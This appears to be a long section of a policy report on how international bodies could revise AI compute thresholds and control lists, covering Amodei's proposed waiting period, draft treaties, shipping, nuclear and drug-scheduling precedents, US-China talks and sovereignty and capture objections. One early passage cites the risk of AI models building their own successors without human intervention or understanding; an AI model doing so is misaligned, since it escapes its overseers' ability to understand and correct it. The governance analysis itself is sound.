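A waiting period slows the technology instead of speeding up the rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a US law, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

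The proposed limit, which Lifland quotes in full, would apply when a company develops a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, and the essay suggests they may soon be able to do this.

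Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Parekh notes that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from competitors and investors. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

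Estimates suggest the effect is a delay of weeks or months. Lifland's estimates come from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
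|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

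The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped pacing would buy "an extra year or two". The two sets of estimates agree, but this is weak support for either because both rely on the same group's modelling.

Even so, a waiting period may achieve more than postponing one training run. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial", according to Constantin. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though the true figure may be slightly higher.

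A 126-day delay is about a fifth of the 21 months that a typical Wassenaar change takes to reach EU law. It could help a list that would otherwise be a few months late, but not one a year late. The estimates also concern very advanced AI, so they are a poor guide to how long a waiting period would delay a specific capability, such as a particular hacking ability.

The proposal also needs a threshold, because someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as significant. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Enforcers would also need to see how a company uses its models internally. Another of Amodei's principles would help by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access much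 like employees have.

Another objection is that Chinese companies might not wait. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is far too short for that without an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

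Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A four-month delay by American companies alone could use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security.

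### Comparing the devices

The table ranks the devices by how much revision lag they remove. The figure for ability tests is based on assumed times of five months to build a new test and 12 to 21 months to change an international list.

| Rank | Device | Lag removed | What firms can't be sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catch-all control | All of it, if the exporter knows of a use the rule covers | Whether they have investigated a customer well enough |
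| 2 | Relative threshold | All of it, if only the state of the art has changed | Whether a model will be in the top ten on the day of export |
| 3 | Interim registration | Everything after drafting, but only for the duty to report | Whether the final list will match the draft |
| 4 | Ability threshold | About 7 to 16 months | Whether a model is covered, until someone tests it |
| 5 | Waiting period | None, though it may delay AI progress by a few months | Whether a new model is "significantly" more capable |

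The catch-all control also creates the most uncertainty for firms. A waiting period probably creates the least, because a company at least knows how many days it must wait once the rule applies. Relative thresholds are a poor way to prevent harm, since firms have to follow a changing ranking that is only weakly related to danger.

An ability threshold reduces lag less than the other rules do, but it is the most useful of them for AI if it names a specific harm and an independent institute keeps the test current. Interim registration could cover the months before a new entry takes effect, and a catch-all control could cover known weapons and military uses that the entry misses. Officials would have to run the test on open-weight models before release and have the power to stop publication of any model that failed.

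## A standing international body with power to revise the list

Someone has to keep an ability test current and lower a compute threshold as training needs less compute. A treaty could give both jobs to a permanent international body. Governments would agree once on the aim, such as preventing anyone from training a model that can break into a power company on its own. The body's technical staff would then change the numbers and definitions as evidence came in. The body would have delegated revision authority, meaning it could change a list without a new treaty or every state's consent each time.

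The main attraction of a standing body is speed. Staff who test models all year would probably notice a new ability before a ministry does. They could propose a change themselves, without waiting for an annual meeting. The head of the chemical weapons organisation, by contrast, had to wait for a government to propose listing the Novichok agents. If national laws referred to the body's current list, as Canada's chemical weapons law now does for the schedules, a change would also bind companies on the day it took effect.

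### From a test result to a binding threshold

In a hypothetical example, a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which the treaty allows, and the body's staff test it. The model breaks into a defended company network without help, so the staff want to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table shows two routes. On the emergency route, the body's Director-General can change the threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless governments approve it. This rule comes from a real proposal. The other intervals are assumptions, except the two weeks, which is about how long METR needs for an evaluation.

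| Step | Emergency route | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start testing the model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Staff have a result | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| A second laboratory confirms it | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Staff finish drafting the new threshold | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| Governments and companies finish commenting | – | Day 58 |
| Director-General adopts the change | Day 28 | Day 65 |
| Governments' time to veto it runs out | – | Day 95 |
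| New threshold becomes binding | Day 28 | Day 125 |
| Change lapses without approval | Day 58 | – |

Even the ordinary route takes about four months, while the international lists take 12 to 21 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would grow about twofold in that time, compared with 32-fold during a 20-month lag. A fairly small safety margin would then be enough.

However, the emergency change lapses on day 58, and the ordinary change does not take effect until day 125. Without the governments' approval, the old threshold would return for the 67 days in between, and a company could then start the kind of training run that had caused the alarm.

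A lower threshold would not remove the model that failed the test. The body would need a separate power over that model, or would have to test models before they finished training.

### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty of November 2025 has 15 articles, explains the reasoning behind most of them, and sets three compute thresholds.

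| Threshold | What it applies to | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | New training runs | Banned |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a finished model | Banned |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Needs advance reporting and approval |

For a training run above 10^22 FLOP but below the relevant ban, the developer must hand over its training code and give the body's staff supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The body can demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, so it doesn't have to wait for a finished model as the staff in the invented example did.

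Small groups could still train models without permission. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24.

The 10^23 threshold exists because of models that developers trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so nobody can stop people using them, but governments might still prevent large modifications.

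This threshold would stop some kinds of improvement but not others. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the compute figures that Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 imply that teaching it to use a web browser would take about 10^22 FLOP, and training a second model to pick its best answers would take about 5 × 10^22. The draft would allow both, though the second would need approval. Fine-tuning on better data could take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft would ban.

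Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than compute, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, so the draft depends heavily on the procedure for changing those numbers.

### Who can change the numbers

Three parts of the proposed organisation share this power:

- The Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China, sets policy and the budget. Its decisions need consensus.
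- The Coalition Technical Body tests models, tracks chips and proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards.
- The Director-General runs the technical body. The Council appoints this person for four years, with one possible renewal, and can recall them.

Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If doing nothing would pose a security risk, the Director-General can make emergency changes to the compute thresholds, the number of chips people may keep unmonitored or the boundaries of banned research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so either the United States or China could end a change by withholding consent.

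The draft doesn't specify whether one member could cancel an emergency change before the 30 days are up, but it probably allows this, because it gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and lists no exception for emergencies. In that case, the Director-General could guarantee that a change takes effect but not that it lasts the full 30 days. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. If that is allowed, the Director-General could keep a threshold in place without approval until a member vetoed it.

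The ordinary procedure is also ambiguous. One article has the technical body propose changes to definitions, while another allows it to make them, subject to the veto. If it can only propose them, a change might fail because the Council never acts on it. If it can make them, a change stands unless it is vetoed, so a government that dislikes it has to object openly. The second reading would make the body much faster, and a final treaty should state it plainly.

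Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the Council small, arguing that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties have to consent. A simple calculation supports them. If each member has an independent 90% chance of accepting a change, two members will both accept it 81% of the time, all of ten members 35% of the time, and all 42 Wassenaar members about 1% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Countries outside the Council could recommend amendments to the draft treaty but not vote on them, which many will find hard to accept.

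Scher and colleagues see an advantage in requiring consensus, because it would stop either country from weakening the limits alone. It would also let either country block a tightening, and an unchanged threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, after two years a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used.

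The draft's restrictions on research may hold back this steady progress, but a single discovery could still be a problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The emergency power makes most sense for a jump like that, because at the usual rate the compute needed falls by only about 9% in 30 days, and the Council would have time to decide.

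Amendments to the articles, rather than the technical details, also need the Council's consensus. A conference of all parties would review the agreement every three years, which Scher and colleagues think may not be often enough.

### Other ways to divide the work

A new organisation may not be necessary. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose giving the job to the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. Under their treaty, the institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it, and could add other measures. Developers above the threshold would have to let the institutes or other public bodies test their models at intervals during training. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused.

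This plan uses staff who already test models and leaves enforcement to states. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. If the American institute wanted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the British one wanted 10^24, the treaty would need a vote, a veto or a rule that the lower number applies. The institutes would also have to trust one another's results, because some could examine only models developed in their own country. The British and American institutes have jointly tested two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their countries are close allies.

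Scholefield and colleagues also review how often other proposals would revise their thresholds. Under Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as "every couple of months", which only a body with permanent staff could realistically manage.

The proposals differ widely on the compute threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues compare would begin regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten found four later proposals for outright bans, one starting at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Miotti's lower threshold rose ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 FLOP in the 2023 draft to 10^25 in a 2025 proposal with other co-authors. The plans have different aims, which explains part of the spread. Still, it would be unwise to fix such a number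 in a treaty that is hard to amend.

Some supporters of red lines would therefore leave numbers out of the treaty. The treaty would prohibit, for example, releasing any AI system with a non-trivial chance of killing everyone. A technical body would decide how to measure that chance and what level is too high, and would update both as the science improved. Supporters point to nuclear power and aviation, where regulators set a maximum acceptable risk even though the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

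Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has similar data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The body would have to rely on expert judgement, and experts differ widely. A treaty of this kind would rarely need amendment, but it would leave its most important political decision to the technical body.

A framework convention is a more cautious option. Governments agree on general duties, then add detailed protocols, as they did on climate change. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this model for AI because the duties can be as specific as political will and technical knowledge allow. But governments usually have to negotiate and ratify each protocol, so this model would speed up revisions only if a protocol delegated them to a technical body.

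### What a fast revision can't fix

A body could change a threshold in a day and still get it wrong, because tests of AI models are an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute as saying that tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help someone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous.

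Righetti proposes designing tests that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with AI's help. Researchers would have to use a harmless substitute. Such a trial would take far longer than the 14 days allowed in the example above, so the body would have to choose between acting quickly on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. The emergency procedure is a reasonable compromise because it lets the body act first and gives it a month to gather better evidence.

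Inspectors also need a way to check whether companies obey the new number. Governments now rely mostly on the compute figures that companies report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The study rates 20 ways of using hardware to check compliance and finds that the ones a treaty most needs, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another four years.

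Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would not wait for those chips, because inspectors would at first have constant physical access to monitored data centres. Inspection works only at sites that governments know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more.

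Each cut in the threshold would also make it harder to enforce, because small data centres are hard to find. Even an unchanged threshold gets harder to enforce over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that newer chips fit the same amount of computing into less space, and that improved methods let developers spread a training run over several sites.

### How ship safety rules change

Governments have delegated revisions before, in shipping, nuclear inspections and drug control. The voting rules and waiting times in the legal texts vary widely, and so does how much governments have used the powers.

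The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, oversees the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets rules for ship safety, including fire doors and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had formally accepted it. Members accepted amendments so slowly that governments wrote a new convention in 1974. It incorporated the earlier amendments and introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object.

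Article VIII of the 1974 convention now governs most technical changes. A proposal circulates for at least six months before a vote. Members can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. They set a date, at least a year later, when all members will be treated as having accepted the change. It fails if, by that date, more than a third of members object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after that date, except for states that objected.

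The minimum is therefore 18 months from the vote, or 24 from the start of circulation. Governments came close to this minimum with the security rules for ships and ports that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They adopted the rules on 12 December 2002, and the rules took effect 567 days later, on 1 July 2004. That was almost 34 months after the attacks, although hardly anyone disputed the need to act.

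Tacit acceptance has succeeded in bringing changes into force, and members have amended SOLAS in most years since the early 1980s. But it is not especially fast. In the 2010s members slowed it down by agreeing that amendments should normally take effect only once every four years, because shipowners and builders had found it hard to keep up with constant changes.

The exemption for objectors would cause more trouble with AI than with ships. Other countries can refuse entry to a ship that fails their safety rules, but if one country opted out of a lower training limit, companies could train models there and send the weights anywhere.

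### The nuclear annexes nobody has updated

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. In 1997 it approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. One of the model's two annexes lists activities that governments must declare, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges, and the other lists equipment whose export they must report.

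The Additional Protocol to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safeguards agreements is probably the closest precedent for an AI list. Under Article 16, the IAEA's Board of Governors can amend either of the protocol's annexes on the advice of a working group of experts, which any member state can join. The Board has 35 member states and can approve an amendment by simple majority, though it prefers consensus. The amendment takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol in force. No parliament has to ratify it, and the article gives states no right to opt out.

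The Board does not appear to have used this power in almost 30 years. The equipment annex resembles a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control group, used in the 1990s and has revised many times since. Governments that want to control new equipment can do so through the group, whose members broadly agree, without renegotiating with states that accepted the inspections reluctantly. No one has had a strong reason to propose changes to the annex, even though the four-month rule made them legally easy.

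### How drugs reach the UN schedules

The drug treaties are the most heavily used of the three precedents. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on adding substances to international schedules. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) first assesses most of these substances.

The rules depend on the treaty. Under the 1961 convention, which covers narcotics such as new opioids, the Commission decides by simple majority, and its decision binds each state when that state receives the UN's notice. The Commission can accept or reject WHO's recommendation but can't substitute its own. It can also tell states to apply the strictest controls provisionally while WHO finishes its assessment, a power similar to the Director-General's emergency power in the AI draft. Under the 1971 convention, which covers psychotropic drugs such as amphetamines, two-thirds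 of all the Commission's members must agree, and the decision takes effect 180 days after the notice. A 1988 convention sets the same majority and waiting period for chemicals used to make drugs.

The Commission can act fairly quickly when a powerful government presses for it. In October 2016 the United States asked for controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl, an opioid that was killing thousands of Americans. The Commission voted in favour on 16 March 2017, and the controls took effect on 18 October, about a year after the request.

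Other decisions took much longer. Mephedrone, a stimulant, spread through Europe around 2009, and the EU banned it in December 2010. The Commission did not add it to the international schedules until March 2015. WHO's expert committee had not met between 2006 and 2012. In January 2019, WHO recommended moving cannabis out of the most restrictive category. The Commission put off the vote until December 2020, when it accepted the change by 27 votes to 25.

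The system has become more regular in recent years. WHO's experts meet in the autumn, and the Commission usually votes the following March. The Commission added substances every year from 2015 to 2025 because chemists kept altering drugs slightly to escape the schedules. Developers might alter AI systems in the same way to escape a control list.

| Rules | Votes needed | Shortest time from vote to effect | Actual case | Use |
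|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety | Two-thirds of states voting | 18 months | Security rules: 18.6 months | Most years |
| Nuclear annexes | Majority of the IAEA Board | 4 months | None | Apparently never |
| Narcotics | Majority of the Commission's voting members | On receipt of notice | Cannabis: almost two years from WHO's advice to the vote | Most years since 2015 |
| Psychotropic drugs | Two-thirds of the Commission's members | 180 days from notice | Mephedrone: over four years from the EU ban to the vote | Most years since 2015 |
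| Chemicals for making drugs | Two-thirds of the Commission's members | 180 days from notice | Fentanyl ingredients: about 12 months from request to effect | Occasional |

The legal power to revise a list was not enough to make revision fast. The nuclear annexes have the shortest fixed waiting time in the table but no recorded changes, while the much slower shipping procedure has produced dozens of changes. The drug system became productive when its experts began meeting every year and had a steady supply of new substances to assess. Besides the legal right to change a number, an AI body would need a similar routine, with a duty to test models and publish a recommendation by a set date.

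None of these precedents supports the invented example's four-month ordinary route, let alone its 28-day emergency route. The fentanyl case took three times as long as the ordinary route, even though the danger was clear, the sponsor was influential and there was no serious opposition. An AI body could move faster by voting throughout the year and shortening the 180-day wait, but governments have seldom wanted such speed, even when the treaty allowed it.

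### What exists in late 2026

No international body can currently change a binding rule on AI models for its members. Several do parts of the work.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The resolution that created the panel limits it to summaries that are relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The panel could help governments notice a risk, but it can't propose a list entry, and a yearly report is too infrequent to track individual models.

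The national AI institutes are closer to the technical staff that a treaty would need. Their international network, which has existed since November 2024, includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. It compares testing methods and has no power over companies or governments. Ansari notes that even the British institute has no legal right to test models before release and does so by agreement with developers. The plan of Scholefield and colleagues would require governments to give their institutes that right and to bring in China, where several institutions share the work of an AI institute.

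The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they sell in the EU. The European Commission, whose AI Office represents the EU in the network, can change that threshold without new legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

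The United States and China, the two countries that would sit on the proposed Executive Council, are already holding talks on AI. At a summit in Washington on 24 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a technical dialogue by November, according to *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Xi travelled straight to Washington although the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York, which SIPRI reads as a sign of how much he values direct talks. Trade officials and technology executives also played a larger part than at earlier summits, which made it easier to discuss concrete arrangements.

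The US-China dialogue concerns what the two governments agreed to call "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next step was a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the countries to keep competing over AI. A longer version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

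Neither the dialogue nor the hotline can change a rule that binds companies. As of 17 November, public statements had not made clear who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If Trump remained reluctant, an American veto would stop most changes under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however fast the technical body worked.

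Even so, the talks resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest for working toward a treaty. Their second stage includes secure channels between senior AI officials and advance notice of training runs above an agreed threshold. To make the hotline useful, American and Chinese officials will have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, and update that definition as models improve. The definition would not bind companies, but updating it would give the two governments their first practice at revising an AI threshold together.

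## Sovereignty, capture and the need for stable rules

A standing body could cut the delay in revising control lists from years to months, but only if governments and companies accept changes they may dislike. Governments fear that the body could bind them against their will. Critics of the AI companies and of the great powers worry about who would really control it, and companies complain that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. Each problem has remedies, but most of them slow revision or let someone escape the rules.

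### The sovereignty objection

A government that joins a treaty with a fixed threshold knows what it has agreed to. If an international body can change the threshold later, the government also agrees to rules that nobody has written yet. Suppose a treaty allows training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP, and a country builds its military AI on models just below that limit. If the body then lowers the limit to 10^24, the country has to stop making such models because of a judgement by foreign experts, whom its voters can't remove. It may also suspect that a rival supported the change only after training the models it needed. A government might think that an unwelcome rule about AI could make it lose a war, whereas one about lifeboats would cost it money.

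The US government has repeatedly rejected international authority over AI. In a statement to a UN meeting in 2025, it called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, argues that governance "must be local" and warns against international efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination". Kratsios also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the dialogue as a yearly meeting for discussion, so the US would presumably be much less willing to accept a body that could change binding limits.

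The administration also opposes such bodies when other countries would run them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, ahead of their leaders' summit in Miami in December. Later in September, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts with Xi Jinping's.

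China is more open to international oversight than the United States. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, speaking straight after Kratsios in September 2025, said, "We support the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance" (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). A year later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. At the Security Council that month, China rejected a "quest for digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, 2026).

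None of these statements commits China to obey a limit it voted against. China has a veto in the Security Council, so it could support oversight there without risk of being overruled. Russia's deputy ambassador told the same meeting that each state should decide its own controls and that international dialogue must rest on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

The UN official Amandeep Gill has tried to calm such fears, saying in 2025 that the UN's work on AI involved no "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states. That is true of the UN's panel and its dialogue, which have no power over anyone, but it would not be true of a body to which states had delegated the authority to revise control lists.

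A better reply is that most countries already live under AI rules they did not agree to. A Malaysian data centre that uses American chips has to follow US export rules, although Malaysia has no vote on them. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. An international body would give Malaysia more influence than it has now. But this argument would do little to persuade the United States or China, and a limit on training would achieve little without them.

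### NRDC v. EPA

Even if the United States joined such a treaty, a changed threshold might not bind American companies. In the closest precedent, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2006) explains that methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that farmers inject into soil before planting, damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed that developed countries would stop making and using methyl bromide by 2005. They allowed exceptions for "critical uses", which they would settle at yearly meetings.

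In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly made, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. An earlier decision allowed new production only where stocks were insufficient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the evidence suggested that American stocks were at least 8,942 tonnes. It also let other users draw on those stocks.

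The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that US law required the EPA to follow the Protocol, and therefore also the decisions on exceptions that the Protocol let its members make. In August 2006, the appeals court in Washington ruled that these decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Unless Congress acts, such decisions are political commitments, and other countries can enforce them only through negotiation.

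Randolph imagines that the United States ratifies a treaty with Germany and France to save fossil fuel, and that the three countries' representatives later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that this had changed American law. If it had, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or a treaty would have changed without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court thought this would raise "serious constitutional questions", but it read the statute in a way that avoided them.

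The ruling is narrow. Judge Harry Edwards, concurring, stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty and did not interpret its words, and that the court had not settled whether an international tribunal's rulings bind American courts. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in the United States. Legal scholars also disputed the 2006 ruling. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments, and Cotter (2008) argued that the ruling itself violated the separation of powers.

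The case also suggests a way around the problem. The Protocol distinguishes the yearly decisions from "adjustments", which tighten the limits on substances it already covers. Congress had defined the Protocol to include adjustments, so the court had no reason to doubt them. Congress could do the same for an AI treaty by passing a law that automatically adopts each new threshold. The constitutional question would remain open, though, and a company forced to abandon a billion-dollar training run would have good reason to litigate it.

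A safer law would let the US Bureau of Industry and Security copy each new threshold into its own regulations. The bureau can already issue a binding export rule in a day, so this need not take long. But it could also refuse, or take years, as it took years to adopt the corrected text on intrusion software.

Congress can also limit an agency in advance. After the 1997 adjustment, it required the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the other members had brought the deadline forward in 1999, the EPA could not have used that provision to follow them.

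### What the replies to the sovereignty objection cost

An opt-out is the simplest way to protect a state that dislikes a change, but it reduces coverage, because companies could move their training runs there. The other members could refuse to sell chips to that state, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with outsiders. This might deter a small country from opting out, but it would hardly deter the United States, which designs most of the chips, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

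A veto lets a state protect itself without becoming a haven for companies, because a change that one government blocks takes effect nowhere and the old threshold remains. But allowing vetoes takes time even when nobody uses one. In the hypothetical four-month procedure, the veto period takes up 30 of the 125 days. A government might also use its veto as leverage on other issues, for example by blocking an AI threshold to win a concession on tariffs.

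Expiry dates let states accept a change on a trial basis. Evans (2019), in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, recommended them for all new controls on emerging technologies because early entries tend to describe a technology in words instead of setting measurable limits. Evans estimated that up to four years could pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it, so some early entries would be outdated before those countries adopted them.

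When a temporary cut to an AI threshold expires, the old limit returns, but it is looser in effect than before because training methods have improved. Suppose the body lowers a limit from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for one year, and governments fail to renew the change. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the restored limit of 10^25 allows models as capable as those that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. It would be safer for a change to stay in force after its end date until governments voted to undo it, though many governments would no longer regard that as an expiry date.

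The most promising reply is to limit the body to changing numbers, as the Montreal Protocol does. Its members try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can adopt one if it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries that vote. The adjustment binds every member six months after the official notice, with no opt-out. The United States accepted this voting rule when it ratified the treaty's 1990 amendment, so it has agreed to a procedure in which other countries could outvote it. In practice, though, members have agreed on adjustments by consensus, and the chemicals involved mattered much less to national security than AI does.

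Members still have to ratify an amendment to add a new substance. A similar AI body could lower a compute threshold but could not add a test for hacking ability. It therefore couldn't respond to most gains in capability after a model's release.

A treaty could also cap the size of each change. If the body could lower a threshold by no more than a factor of three a year, it could match the estimated improvement in training methods. But after a discovery as large as the transformer, the threshold would be about 7.2 times too high, and it would stay that way because keeping up with ordinary progress would use up the whole yearly allowance.

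### The capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An AI regulator would be especially exposed to it because most people who understand the newest models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them. Those companies also own the models, their training records and most of the computers needed for large tests. A company could use this position to keep a limit loose, or to support a strict limit that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

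Delegated revision makes capture more tempting and harder to spot. A company that wants to change a treaty has to persuade many governments in public, but it might only have to persuade a few dozen experts to change a number in an annex, within weeks and on a question that hardly any journalist could follow.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the complaint about smaller rivals in response to Amodei's proposed US law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because its audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

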